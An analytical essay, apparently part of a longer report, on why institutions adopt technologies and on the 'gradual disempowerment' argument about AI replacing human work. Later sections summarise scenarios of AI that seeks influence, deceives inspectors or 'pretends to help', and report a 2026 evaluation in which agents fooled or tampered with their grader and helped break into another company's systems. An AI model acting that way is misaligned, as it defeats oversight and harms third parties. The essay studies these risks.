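- Normative copying happens when professionals with the same training bring the same methods to every employer.

These processes can help explain why institutions adjust to new technology. A school does not compete in the cloth market, but it may teach punctuality because an inspector demands it, because a respected school in the next town teaches it, or because its head learned at training college that good schools do.

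The sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker published the classic test in 1983. They studied 167 American cities between 1880 and 1935, when many cities began to hire officials by examination instead of giving the jobs to supporters of the party in power. The reform spread quickly in states that required it of their cities, including New York and Massachusetts, and slowly elsewhere. Until about 1915, characteristics such as a city's size and share of immigrants helped predict whether it would adopt the reform, which suggests that early adopters had particular problems to solve. After that, these characteristics predicted very little. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that hiring by examination had become what a proper city government did, so cities adopted it whether or not they had much use for it.

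The data on the early cities are convincing, but Tolbert and Zucker did not measure legitimacy directly. Their conclusion about the later cities rests on the fact that differences between cities stopped predicting adoption. By 1915 many of the cities with the greatest need had already adopted the reform, so those that remained may have been too similar for their differences to predict anything. Later cities could also have copied earlier ones for the sensible reason that they had learned examinations worked.

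A later study came closer to separating these motives by looking at what organisations did with a practice after adopting it. James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell (1997) examined total quality management, a set of methods for improving work, in more than 2,700 American hospitals. Early adopters tended to adapt the methods to their own needs, while later ones were more likely to adopt the standard version. Hospitals that used the standard version gained legitimacy but improved less in efficiency. This pattern would be expected if late adopters cared more about how they looked. However, hospitals compete for patients and staff, and a good reputation helps attract both.

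### A monopoly that automated slowly

The American telephone company AT&T replaced its switchboard operators with machines while it was a regulated monopoly, beginning after competition had weakened. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, report that automatic switching dates from 1889, but that AT&T installed its first dial telephones only in 1919 and did not finish the conversion until 1978. AT&T had faced more competition in 1907, when independent companies had about half of the country's telephones. Some of these companies used automatic switching before AT&T did.

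AT&T's managers did not want mechanical switching at first. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, they valued the operators' flexibility and intelligence and thought that dialling would shift more of the work to customers. They changed course because manual switchboards could not keep up with the growing network. The number of possible connections rises much faster than the number of subscribers, from 4,950 pairs among 100 subscribers to about 50 million among 10,000. By the 1920s AT&T was the country's largest employer, and operators made up more than half of its workforce. Feigenbaum and Gross report in *Answering the Call of Automation* that the company mechanised over half of the American network between 1920 and 1940.

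Regulation gave AT&T another reason to buy machines. Regulators set telephone rates to limit the company's return on its capital. Suppose the limit was 8% and AT&T could raise money at 6%. Every million dollars of approved equipment would then add $20,000 a year to its profits, while a million dollars spent on operators' wages would add nothing. A company in that position might buy machines even if they made telephone service slightly more expensive. Feigenbaum and Gross agree that regulation encouraged capital investment, so they look for another cause of the delay.

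Their main explanation is that operators' work was connected to almost everything else the company did. Replacing operators meant changing equipment, prices, accounting, billing and dealings with customers. Even after AT&T had solved these problems, the machines saved little in small rural exchanges, where calls were easy to connect by hand. AT&T installed them there only as the technology improved and the exchanges grew.

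The case shows that a technology can transform an organisation that has little to fear from rivals. It is weaker evidence that insiders will adopt a technology that harms their organisation, because automatic switching solved a serious problem for AT&T as a whole. The regulated return most resembles the cloth monopoly example, except that customers would bear the cost instead of shareholders.

### The network that Soviet ministries did not want

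The Soviet Union had almost no domestic market rivalry, and its leaders were enthusiastic about computers. In the 1960s the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov designed a national network to help run the planned economy. *The Soviet web* (Reynolds, 2017) describes a plan for about 20,000 computers at factories and other sites, which would send data through regional centres to a hub in Moscow. The plan would cost 20 billion roubles and take 30 years. When the Politburo considered it in 1970, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, won approval for a different plan, which allowed factories to have computers but included no network to link them.

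In his history of the project, *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters blames competition among self-interested institutions. He told the anthropologist Ilana Gershon in an interview that economic bureaucracies could resist reform because they were free to pursue their own interest in the status quo. The central statistical office and the state planning agency had both wanted to dominate the network. The historian Slava Gerovitch recounts in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015) that ministries did not want to share information, so they built separate systems that could not communicate. Officials therefore promoted computers that strengthened their own ministry and resisted a network that would have exposed it.

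Cost and technology could also explain the decision. Reynolds doubts that early mainframes could have processed so much data, and a finance minister could reject a bill for 20 billion roubles on cost alone. But the Soviet Union went on to spend heavily on separate systems. The CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), written by an outside contractor, puts expected spending on computing in the economy between 1966 and 1985 at 24.5 billion roubles. The network might have cost far more than Glushkov estimated, but the state was clearly willing to pay for computers.

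The CIA's contractor also found resistance inside the factories. After two decades, only 8.4% of the country's roughly 44,000 industrial enterprises had computerised management systems. Factory managers routinely asked for more supplies than they needed and hid how much they could produce, so that the ministry would not raise their targets. If an inspector caught them, they could sometimes blame a calculating error, an excuse that would be harder to use with a computer. One radio factory did send its ministry accurate computer reports of what it needed, but the ministry kept cutting its supplies.

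Computers that controlled machinery spread faster than those used for management. Between 1981 and 1985, Soviet enterprises installed an average of 520 process-control systems a year, but only 180 management systems. This fits the incentive explanation, since an enterprise could use a computer to regulate a furnace without showing the ministry how much steel it could make. Process control may also have been easier to get working. The most widely used mainframes broke down about once a week. The contractor accepted that poor equipment had slowed computerisation, but judged the incentives more important.

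Rivalry influenced adoption where officials felt it directly. In the early 1950s, Soviet newspapers were denouncing "thinking machines" as a capitalist fantasy while the Academy of Sciences and an industrial ministry secretly built computers for military calculations. According to Nautilus, the military recognised the danger of being left behind. Factory managers faced no comparable danger. According to the CIA's contractor, market pressure, corporate autonomy and computer companies' sales efforts had helped spread computers in the United States but were largely missing in the Soviet Union.

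Internal incentives therefore spread a technology if the people with the power to approve it expect to gain, and can block it just as effectively if those people expect to lose. Predicting which will happen requires knowing who can approve or block the technology and how it would affect each of them. Because the outcome depends on these people, this mechanism cannot by itself explain why technology seems to advance in the same direction across many societies, unless similar people hold power in all of them.

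### Why organisations adopt AI

Most companies that adopt AI have rivals, which makes it hard to separate internal incentives from competitive pressure. Government agencies are a clearer case. In April 2025 the White House budget office ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to using AI and appoint chief AI officers, and gave the larger agencies 180 days to publish an AI strategy. This is coercive copying in DiMaggio and Powell's sense. Rivalry still plays a part, because the order carried out a presidential policy of maintaining American dominance in AI, but a benefits office that ignored AI would not lose claimants to another country. Agencies were also already adopting AI before the order. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, counted 571 uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024.

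Executives issue similar instructions inside companies. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the head of the online shopping company Shopify, told staff that performance reviews would cover their use of AI. Encouragement from employers seems to increase use a great deal. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reports a survey of Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect. Where employers encouraged the use of chatbots, 83% of workers had used them, compared with 47% elsewhere. Part of the gap may be because employers encourage chatbots where they are most useful. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average.

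In a 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives by IBM, which sells AI services, 64% said that fear of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. The executives also reported that only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. Jedlička applies the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy to AI. In Merton's example, customers expect a bank to fail, withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Executives can make AI widespread in a similar way, by buying it because they expect everyone else to. But a company that doesn't adopt AI will lose business only if AI actually makes its rivals cheaper or better, or if customers and investors believe that it does.

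By early 2026, many firms were adopting AI for benefits they expected rather than benefits they had seen. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said that AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Adopting AI before seeing benefits may be reasonable because the technology is improving quickly, so the survey does not show that the executives were only following fashion.

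Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, offers an explanation based on what managers can see. Wages are among the most visible costs in a company's accounts, so a hiring freeze improves the figures almost at once. The harm from losing experienced staff, or from not training new ones, appears later and is harder to trace to the decision. By then the manager who made it may have moved on. The paper synthesises other work and does not measure how often this happens. It cites a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. AI has improved so much since then that the 19% figure is a poor guide to programming today. The programmers' mistaken belief is still relevant, because it shows that a manager who asks staff whether AI is helping may get a sincere but wrong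 answer.

Some managers have reason to resist AI. If a manager's pay and rank depend on how many people they supervise, as Galbraith's account of growth would suggest, software that replaces half the department threatens both. Such a manager can claim that there are many tasks AI cannot do. Lütke anticipated this in his instructions to Shopify's staff, which required any team that wanted more people to show first why AI could not do the work.

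## How the gradual disempowerment argument works, and which mechanisms it uses

Executives who buy AI for fear of falling behind and managers who freeze hiring to improve this year's figures are each deciding for one company. The gradual disempowerment argument is about where such decisions could lead if they continue until AI does most of the work that people now do for firms, governments and each other. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, then presented a shorter version, *Position*, at a leading machine-learning conference.

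Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in them step by step. People could lose control of the resulting society even if each AI system does what its owner asks. In the better-known stories of AI catastrophe, by contrast, an AI system turns on its makers and seizes power.

### Six claims and a missing premise

Kulveit and colleagues build the argument from six claims:

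1. People take part in large systems such as economies and governments. These systems mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them this way: deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' need for human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both of these will weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
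4. Where the systems already reward harmful outcomes, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If the failures go far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The third and sixth claims are conditional, and the six claims don't include the premise that people will actually hand their work over to AI. Kulveit and colleagues supply that premise separately, with a list of ten pressures to adopt AI. The argument therefore needs one mechanism that leads people to adopt AI and another that turns adoption into a loss of influence. The story of the mill owner helps explain adoption but hardly helps explain the loss of influence. Power looms put hand weavers out of work, but the mills still needed people to run the looms,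 and the town's shops still needed those people's wages.

Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different from earlier machines. Those took over narrow tasks, so people could move to others, but AI may come to do nearly all mental work better than people can. They describe two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people are well off, perhaps because they own shares or receive state payments, but they have little say in an economy that mostly serves ends other than theirs. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

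### Why institutions serve the people they need

The central idea is that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and workers' pay has stayed at about 60% of GDP for over a century. Someone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because many strangers work for their own gain, and because the buyer has also earned money by doing something useful. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police. Ideas and customs spread only if people repeat them, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to lose the people who spread it.

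The gradual disempowerment argument relies on a functional explanation of the kind that Cohen and Elster argued over, in which institutions serve people partly because doing so helps keep the institutions going. For example, when a state pays for schools, educated people produce more and pay more tax, which pays for an army and officials. A state with a strong army and competent officials tends to last, and so do its schools. This feedback loop would no longer protect the schools if AI companies came to produce most of the country's output and pay most of its tax, because the state could then do just as well without educating anyone.

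The loop works differently in the three systems. Culture comes closest to meeting Elster's requirements for a functional explanation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that customs that badly harmed their own communities tended to disappear when those communities lost out to others. This can happen without anyone intending or noticing it.

In states, the loop often works through what rulers want. A king who grants a parliament in return for taxes knows what he is getting, so his reasons explain the parliament and no functional explanation is needed. If anything, this makes the danger more immediate, because selection might take generations to remove a parliament that no longer made the state stronger, while a king who no longer needed the taxes could dissolve it at once.

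The loop is weakest in the economy. Suppose the economy consists of 100 equal firms. Each pays £100 in wages, and the workers spend all their pay evenly across the 100 firms. A firm that replaces its staff with software saves £100, less the price of the software, and loses only £1 in sales. If every firm does this, each loses £100 in sales, unless the firms' owners or the software's makers spend more. Firms as a group depend on workers having money to spend, but this gives no single firm a reason to employ them. Elster found the same gap between collective and individual interest in the claim that labour-saving inventions exist because they benefit capitalists as a class.

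Evidence for the central idea is scarce. Kulveit and colleagues say the importance of society's dependence on people is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it. That may be true, but it also means nobody can compare societies that need people with societies that don't. The closest comparison is a state that lives on oil revenue instead of taxes, and even that state needs soldiers and officials.

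There are also many cases in which being depended on did people little good. The landlords of eastern Europe depended entirely on their peasants and responded by tying them to the land. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explore when dependence leads to better treatment. The model has several lineages of AI, each made up of many copies of the same trained software. A copy can either help people, which slows its own lineage's growth, or devote itself entirely to multiplying.

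Help makes people better able to support AI, but if that support goes to every lineage, those that gave no help benefit just as much and grow faster. Depending on people is therefore not enough to make helping them pay. People also have to direct their support to the lineages that helped. In the model they do this after a failure that hits all the copies in a lineage at once, by choosing which copies to restore. Suppose helping costs a tenth of a copy's growth, such a failure happens in one generation in 20, and people can tell perfectly which copies helped. If *p* is the chance of a failure and *c* the cost of helping, selection favours a lineage whose copies help with probability

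*p*/*c* = 0.05/0.1 = 0.5

In the model, the favoured share falls to zero if people can't tell helpful copies from unhelpful ones better than chance, or if AI becomes good enough at restoring itself. These conditions are not forecasts, and nobody knows the real values.

The same reasoning applies to the weaving town. An owner who pays for a hospital gets healthier weavers, but so do the other mills that might hire them. The weavers are more likely to get their hospital if they can refuse to work for owners who don't contribute. An institution's dependence on people gives them influence when they can withhold what it needs, as they do through strikes, boycotts and votes. The two supports in the second claim are therefore connected, because dependence gives the deliberate acts much of their force.

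Lo and Zhao also find that, in their model, AI that cannot restore itself never drives the human population to zero, because its own growth fails as people decline. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that the damage from harmful ideologies is limited as long as they need living believers. This dependence does protect people from extinction, but it doesn't protect them from subjugation, since lords also depended on the serfs they kept unfree.

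### Ten pressures to adopt AI

The table sorts the ten pressures that Kulveit and colleagues list by the mechanism behind each.

| System | Pressure | How it leads to adoption | Mechanism | Needs rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Competitive pressure | Firms that keep strict human oversight lose business to firms that let AI decide | Competitive pressure | Yes |
| Economy | Scalability | Investors favour businesses that can copy their workforce for the price of computing | Selection among firms, through the flow of capital | Partly |
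| Economy | Governance gaps | Employers owe taxes and legal protections for people but few for AI | Missing restraint, which makes AI relatively cheap | No |
| Economy | Anticipatory disinvestment | People and firms stop building skills that they expect AI to replace | Self-fulfilling expectation, then lock-in | No |
| Culture | Supply of companionship | AI offers patience, affection and teaching that are hard to get from people | Direct benefit to the user | No |
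| Culture | Missing cultural defences | People have not yet learned to handle convincing fakes, propaganda and artificial partners | Missing restraint | No |
| Culture | Network effects | Staying out costs more as more of social life passes through AI | Lock-in | No |
| States | Geopolitical competition | Countries that rely on people for defence and planning fall behind those that rely on AI | Competitive pressure between states | Yes |
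| States | Administrative efficiency | Agencies get faster, cheaper and more consistent work | Incentives inside institutions | No |
| States | Enhanced control | Rulers get officials who don't disobey or build up power of their own | Incentives inside institutions | No |

Two of the ten mechanisms depend on competition, and a third partly depends on it. The other seven could operate in a world with one government and one company in each industry. For example, if a clerk costs £40,000 in wages and £10,000 in payroll tax and insurance, and software for the same job costs £45,000, a monopoly would save £5,000 by switching. It would save money only because the law taxes the clerk and not the software.

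The two entries for missing restraint explain less than the others. A lack of social defences doesn't make anyone fall in love with a chatbot, but it lets another cause, such as loneliness, have more effect. Anticipatory disinvestment explains both why people adopt AI and why adoption is hard to reverse. If hardly anyone trains as a translator for 20 years, a country that regrets relying on AI translation will have few translators left to train new ones. The list omits sunk capital, which could also make adoption hard to reverse.

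Kulveit and colleagues write in their summary that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." This claim about selection fits a law firm whose competitors charge half as much. It doesn't fit someone who prefers human friends to an AI companion. Friends may have less time for that person, but no user of AI companions takes the person's place. The claim also doesn't fit a benefits office, because its claimants can't go elsewhere. The summary therefore gives competition a larger role than the list supports.

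The table lists the pressures but doesn't show their relative importance. Convenience, low cost and the wish for control explain why people who want AI adopt it, but not why people who would rather avoid it might adopt it anyway. To explain that, the argument depends on competition or on network effects, which can wear down people's reluctance by making it lonelier and more awkward not to use AI.

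The paper's survey of earlier work cites Dafoe on how competition constrains societies. The sentence about displacement needs something like his mechanism, which works mainly where the disadvantage of refusing AI compounds. A country that insisted on human judges probably wouldn't fall further behind each year, but one that kept AI out of scientific research might.

### Christiano, Critch and Hendrycks

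Some earlier arguments about AI reach similar conclusions by other mechanisms. Christiano's Alignment Forum essay *What failure looks like* (2019) begins with goals that are easy to measure. Machine learning works by trying many things and keeping what scores well, so it helps most with goals that can be scored. For example, a police force can use it to reduce the number of reported crimes. Preventing crime is much harder to measure, and the easiest way to reduce reports may be to discourage people from making them. As the methods improve, the gap between the measured result and the intended one widens.

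This resembles what happened to writing under machine-scored examinations, Winner's example of reverse adaptation. Organisations adopt AI for mostly institutional reasons, since each wants better figures and AI delivers them. Christiano argues that opting out won't work because states are rivals. Some may slow down, he writes, but they will quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

The essay's other scenario depends on selection during training. Training searches through a huge number of possible AI behaviors and keeps those that perform well. An AI that sought influence for itself would also perform well, since performing well is a good way to be given more influence, so training might keep it. Many such systems could then behave usefully until some crisis made it more rewarding to stop. This scenario doesn't require competition between firms, and Christiano even lists competition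 among the things that could keep influence-seekers from taking over.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) treats competition as the main mechanism. In his main story, companies sell software that does much of a manager's job. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all adopt it. The most automated firms increasingly trade with each other and form a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it. People get cheap goods for a time, while boards and regulators lose track of what the firms are doing. Eventually the web uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

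Critch then changed the details so that AI replaces engineers before managers in one version and the banks automate instead of being bypassed in another, but the ending is the same. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going, whoever is in front, and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. For the same reason, he thinks fixing or shutting down a particular AI system or company would not be enough, and that people also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

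The variations show that the story doesn't depend on who acts first, but all of them include competition, so they can't show how much the story depends on it. Competition also doesn't explain the whole story, because it can force every mill to use the cheapest loom but doesn't determine what the owner does with the profit. If each automated firm really worked for its shareholders, they could use their dividends to buy food and clean water. Critch avoids this problem by having the firms' software pursue opaque goals left over from its training, so part of the harm comes from AI that doesn't do what its owners want. Kulveit and colleagues rely much less on this assumption. They worry that most people would have neither dividends nor wages.

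Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems themselves will meet all the conditions for natural selection. He expects unpleasant traits to spread. For example, an AI instructed not to get *caught* breaking the law has more options than one instructed never to break it, so it will tend to earn more, and companies will buy more AIs like it. Competition drives the process, and Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could stop it.

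Some of this is again imitation rather than selection. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Google's Chrome displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer, but Microsoft survived and, like the reluctant mill owner, copied the winner. Its current browser uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

The larger difficulty is the step from "selection acts on AI" to "selection favours selfish AI". Hendrycks cites the Price equation to support the first claim, but the equation can't show which traits will be associated with faster growth. Whether deceit is one of them depends on the buyers, and a company that catches its AI falsifying the accounts will probably not buy that AI again.

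Lo and Zhao make this conditional, and their model shows how punishment can go wrong. Suppose that helping people reduces an AI's growth by 10% and pretending to help reduces it by 15%. Inspectors wrongly judge one in ten honest helpers unhelpful but never detect a pretender. With a 30% penalty for systems judged unhelpful, honest helpers grow fastest. With a 90% penalty, pretenders grow fastest, because honest helpers lose so much when inspectors make a mistake. Christiano had given a similar warning without numbers: if people give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for gaining influence.

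Much of what these writers imagined is now ordinary. In 2023 Hendrycks described AI agents that worked with little supervision as a future development. Lo and Zhao report that in September 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem. They also describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI involving roughly 1,200 agents. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 helped break into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face.

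The evaluation supports Christiano's worry about scores more directly than Hendrycks's worry about markets, because customers had not chosen these agents for their cunning. The 10,000 agents are also weaker evidence of a large evolving population than they seem, because copies that share the same trained software differ very little and may count as one variant for the purposes of selection.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, adds a stage that earlier accounts mostly left out. Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with other people who work with AI assistants. If these teams are more efficient than people working alone, they could win even if their work reflects people's values less well. A translator or journalist whose colleague uses an AI assistant would then face the same choice as the mill owner.

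### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička criticises the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for leaving out negative feedback. In both arguments, people look on while their society slides towards disaster, which Jedlička thinks is bad sociology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than the textile workers were. Jedlička expects people who live off AI and people who have lost their place to it to form opposing political blocs.

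The charge is too strong as a description of the paper. Kulveit and colleagues say that strikes, boycotts, protests and revolution help constrain institutions today, as does the chance that soldiers and police will refuse orders. They also propose ways to slow the process, including taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI may own, and laws that require human oversight. The paper therefore does describe checks on the process, but it also gives reasons to expect each of them to weaken. Strikers lose their leverage once AI can do their jobs. A government with automated police need not worry that its officers will sympathise with a crowd, and good enough surveillance could let it stop a protest before it began.

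Kulveit and colleagues expect regulation to weaken over time in two ways. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. A remedy in one system can also make people more dependent on another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food again, but they now depend on a government that no longer relies on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say only that such remedies can backfire. Whether they do depends on how well people can still control their government by other means, such as votes and protests.

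Jedlička's argument is stronger for the years in between. Workers can strike until AI can do their jobs, and police officers can refuse to shoot until governments automate the police. Kulveit and colleagues say little about who would fight whom in this period or what they might win. Their central idea implies that resistance is most likely to succeed early, while institutions still need people.

Workers may start resisting late, in part because they may be doing well at first. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified picture of automation, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. Christiano likewise expected people to get richer for a while. The machine-breakers of 1811, by contrast, had seen their wages fall. Workers whose pay was rising would have less reason to strike,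 and by the time it fell, employers might need little of their labor.

Jedlička argues that resistance could come sooner because people react to what they think is coming. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social upheaval brought on by the expectation of very powerful AI. If enough people believed they were about to lose their leverage, they might use it while they still had it. This is the most valuable part of the critique because it identifies a way for resistance to arrive in time. But expectations can also weaken resistance, since people who think AI is inevitable may instead retrain, buy shares in AI companies or give up.

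The historical cases show that people resist new machines, but not that their resistance succeeds. The government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers, and the power looms stayed. Jedlička admits that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt. Given these concessions, the critique is a good reason to expect a wider range of outcomes, including violent ones, but a weaker reason to think that people would keep their influence.

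Jedlička also doubts that every country would respond to AI in the same way. The European Union has a tradition of regulating markets and protecting workers, and China's Communist Party keeps tight control over its economy, so either might restrict AI where the United States did not. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least power. This argument depends on rivalry between states. Most of the ten pressures would lead countries to adopt AI even if they had no rivals, but a country that had decided against it could resist for much longer if no stronger neighbour threatened it.

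## Is the pressure to adopt AI greater than for earlier general-purpose technologies?

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, reached 100 million users in about two months. That speed alone doesn't show that people have to adopt AI, though it is often cited as evidence that they do, because technologies also spread quickly when they are cheap or pleasant. If tea reached every house in the weaving town within five years, and power looms took thirty to reach every mill, a family could still go without tea and lose nothing else.

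If firms are under pressure to adopt a technology, meaning that they lose by abstaining, adopters should have higher profits, growth or survival rates than similar firms that abstain. But the same gap can appear when abstaining firms are only missing an opportunity. In the weaving town, the neighbour with power looms earned 3 pence a yard more than the reluctant owner both before and after the price of cloth fell, yet before it fell the owner could have gone on weaving by hand indefinitely. To tell the two situations apart, researchers also need to know whether firms that abstain are doing worse than they used to.

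### How earlier technologies spread

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The delay varied a lot between technologies and countries, and was shorter for newer technologies.

*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, measures how intensively countries used each technology, because a technology can arrive long before people use it much. Countries that lagged behind closed the gap by an average of 4% a year, which would leave half of it after 17 years. Countries caught up three times as fast in technologies developed since 1925 as in older ones. AI should therefore spread faster than electricity did, even if there is nothing unusual about it.

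American factories took about 40 years to switch to electricity. Thomas Edison's power station in New York opened in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Their share passed half only around 1920. In testimony to the United States Senate, Rinehart (2026) drew on Paul David's explanation of the delay. Manufacturers had arranged their factories around a large central engine, which turned the machines through belts. They gained little by replacing the steam engine with one big electric motor, because the larger gains required redesigning the building and the work. For much of this period, factories that kept their steam engines probably faced little competitive threat from those that had switched.

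Computers spread faster, but firms again needed years to benefit fully. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. Over one year, computers added about as much to output as expected from any investment of the same size. Over five to seven years they added up to five times as much, probably because firms had reorganised their work in the meantime. A small early gap between firms that adopt a technology and firms that don't is therefore poor evidence that the gap will stay small.

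### How many firms use AI, and how much

By one measure, AI has spread unusually fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares how quickly working-age Americans took up AI, the internet and the personal computer after each became a mass-market product. Its data come from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who found that about 40% had used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, within two years, compared with about 20% for the internet after two years and for the personal computer after three. A chatbot needs no new equipment, though, because it runs on computers and internet connections people already have.

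Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on who is surveyed. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports Census Bureau data showing that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. In a separate survey that November, about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. According to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 69% of businesses in the four-country *Firm Data on AI* survey reported using AI. Part of the difference is probably that most American firms are very small, and the Census figure counts a shop with three employees the same as a bank. Use also varies by industry. The safety report gives American rates of 18% in the information sector and 1.4% in construction and agriculture.

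Most of this use is light. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes in his slides *AI as Normal Technology* that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but that people use it in only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. If those adults all used it equally, each would use it for between half an hour and three and a half hours of a 40-hour week. The underlying survey dates from 2024, and use has grown since, but in August 2026 *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) still described adoption among typical American firms as "widespread but shallow".

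Most of these surveys count a firm as an adopter even if it uses AI only to tidy up its emails, though such use puts little pressure on its rivals. The share of firms that have reorganised their work around AI would be a better measure of pressure, and it is surely much smaller than any of the headline figures.

### What firms lose by abstaining

Companies that adopt AI differ from those that don't in so many other ways that simple comparisons between them are almost useless. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) compares American public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, with those that did not. In 2024 the median adopter had revenue of $2,275 million and 2,934 employees, while the median non-adopter had $210 million and 424 employees. Dividing median revenue by median employees gives roughly $775,000 per worker for adopters and $494,000 for non-adopters.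 That difference should not be credited to the chatbot, because large, valuable companies with big research budgets were more likely to buy it early.

Comparing only large companies reduces this problem. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) looks at 500 of the largest American companies between 2016 and 2025 and finds that those with deeper AI adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. But outside the technology sector, less productive companies may have had more reason to try AI, which would hide any benefit. Revenue per employee also does not account for what a company spends on AI.

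The executives Baslandze and colleagues surveyed were more positive. They reported productivity gains and expected larger ones, though the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. They said AI had helped mainly with innovation and demand, and less with cutting costs. If so, the power loom is an imperfect guide to how pressure from AI would work. A firm that uses AI to design a better product can take a rival's customers without lowering its price, but the rival may be able to respond with a better product developed without AI.

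Economists also disagree about whether AI has raised productivity across the economy. In February, Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that Brynjolfsson thought it had. American productivity growth had doubled in 2025, and Brynjolfsson thought firms were starting to benefit from earlier reorganisation. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, also saw signs of AI's effect in revised figures that March. Carollo and colleagues, with several more months of evidence, thought the pickup in productivity mostly had causes that predated generative AI. In November, Furman thought AI was beginning to raise productivity but called the signs "debatable and not large".

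Even if Furman is right, the pressure to use AI could be strong in some industries, because competitors can be forced to adopt something that makes them no more productive as a group. Suppose two law firms usually face each other in court and each wins half of the cases. One starts using AI to prepare twice as many arguments for the same money and wins 60%. The other firm has to do the same, and they go back to winning half each. The courts settle no more disputes than before, so useful output hasn't increased, but either firm would have lost more cases if it had gone without AI while the other used it.

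Good evidence of pressure would come from following similar firms for several years and recording which lost customers or closed. Nobody has had time to do this for current AI systems. A growth advantage of 2% a year can take decades to transform an industry, as calculated in the earlier discussion of selection.

### Reasons to expect more pressure from AI

The evidence so far is consistent with weak pressure to adopt AI in most industries. People who expect the pressure to become much stronger than it was for electricity can point to how much of a firm's costs AI might eventually replace. If work that a technology can do makes up a share *s* of a firm's costs, and the technology cuts the cost of that work to a fraction *f* of what it was, the firm saves *s* × (1 − *f*) of its total costs.

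| Case | *s* | *f* | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power replaces steam power at half the cost | 3% | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| AI does half of all labour at a tenth of the cost | 30% | 0.1 | 27% |

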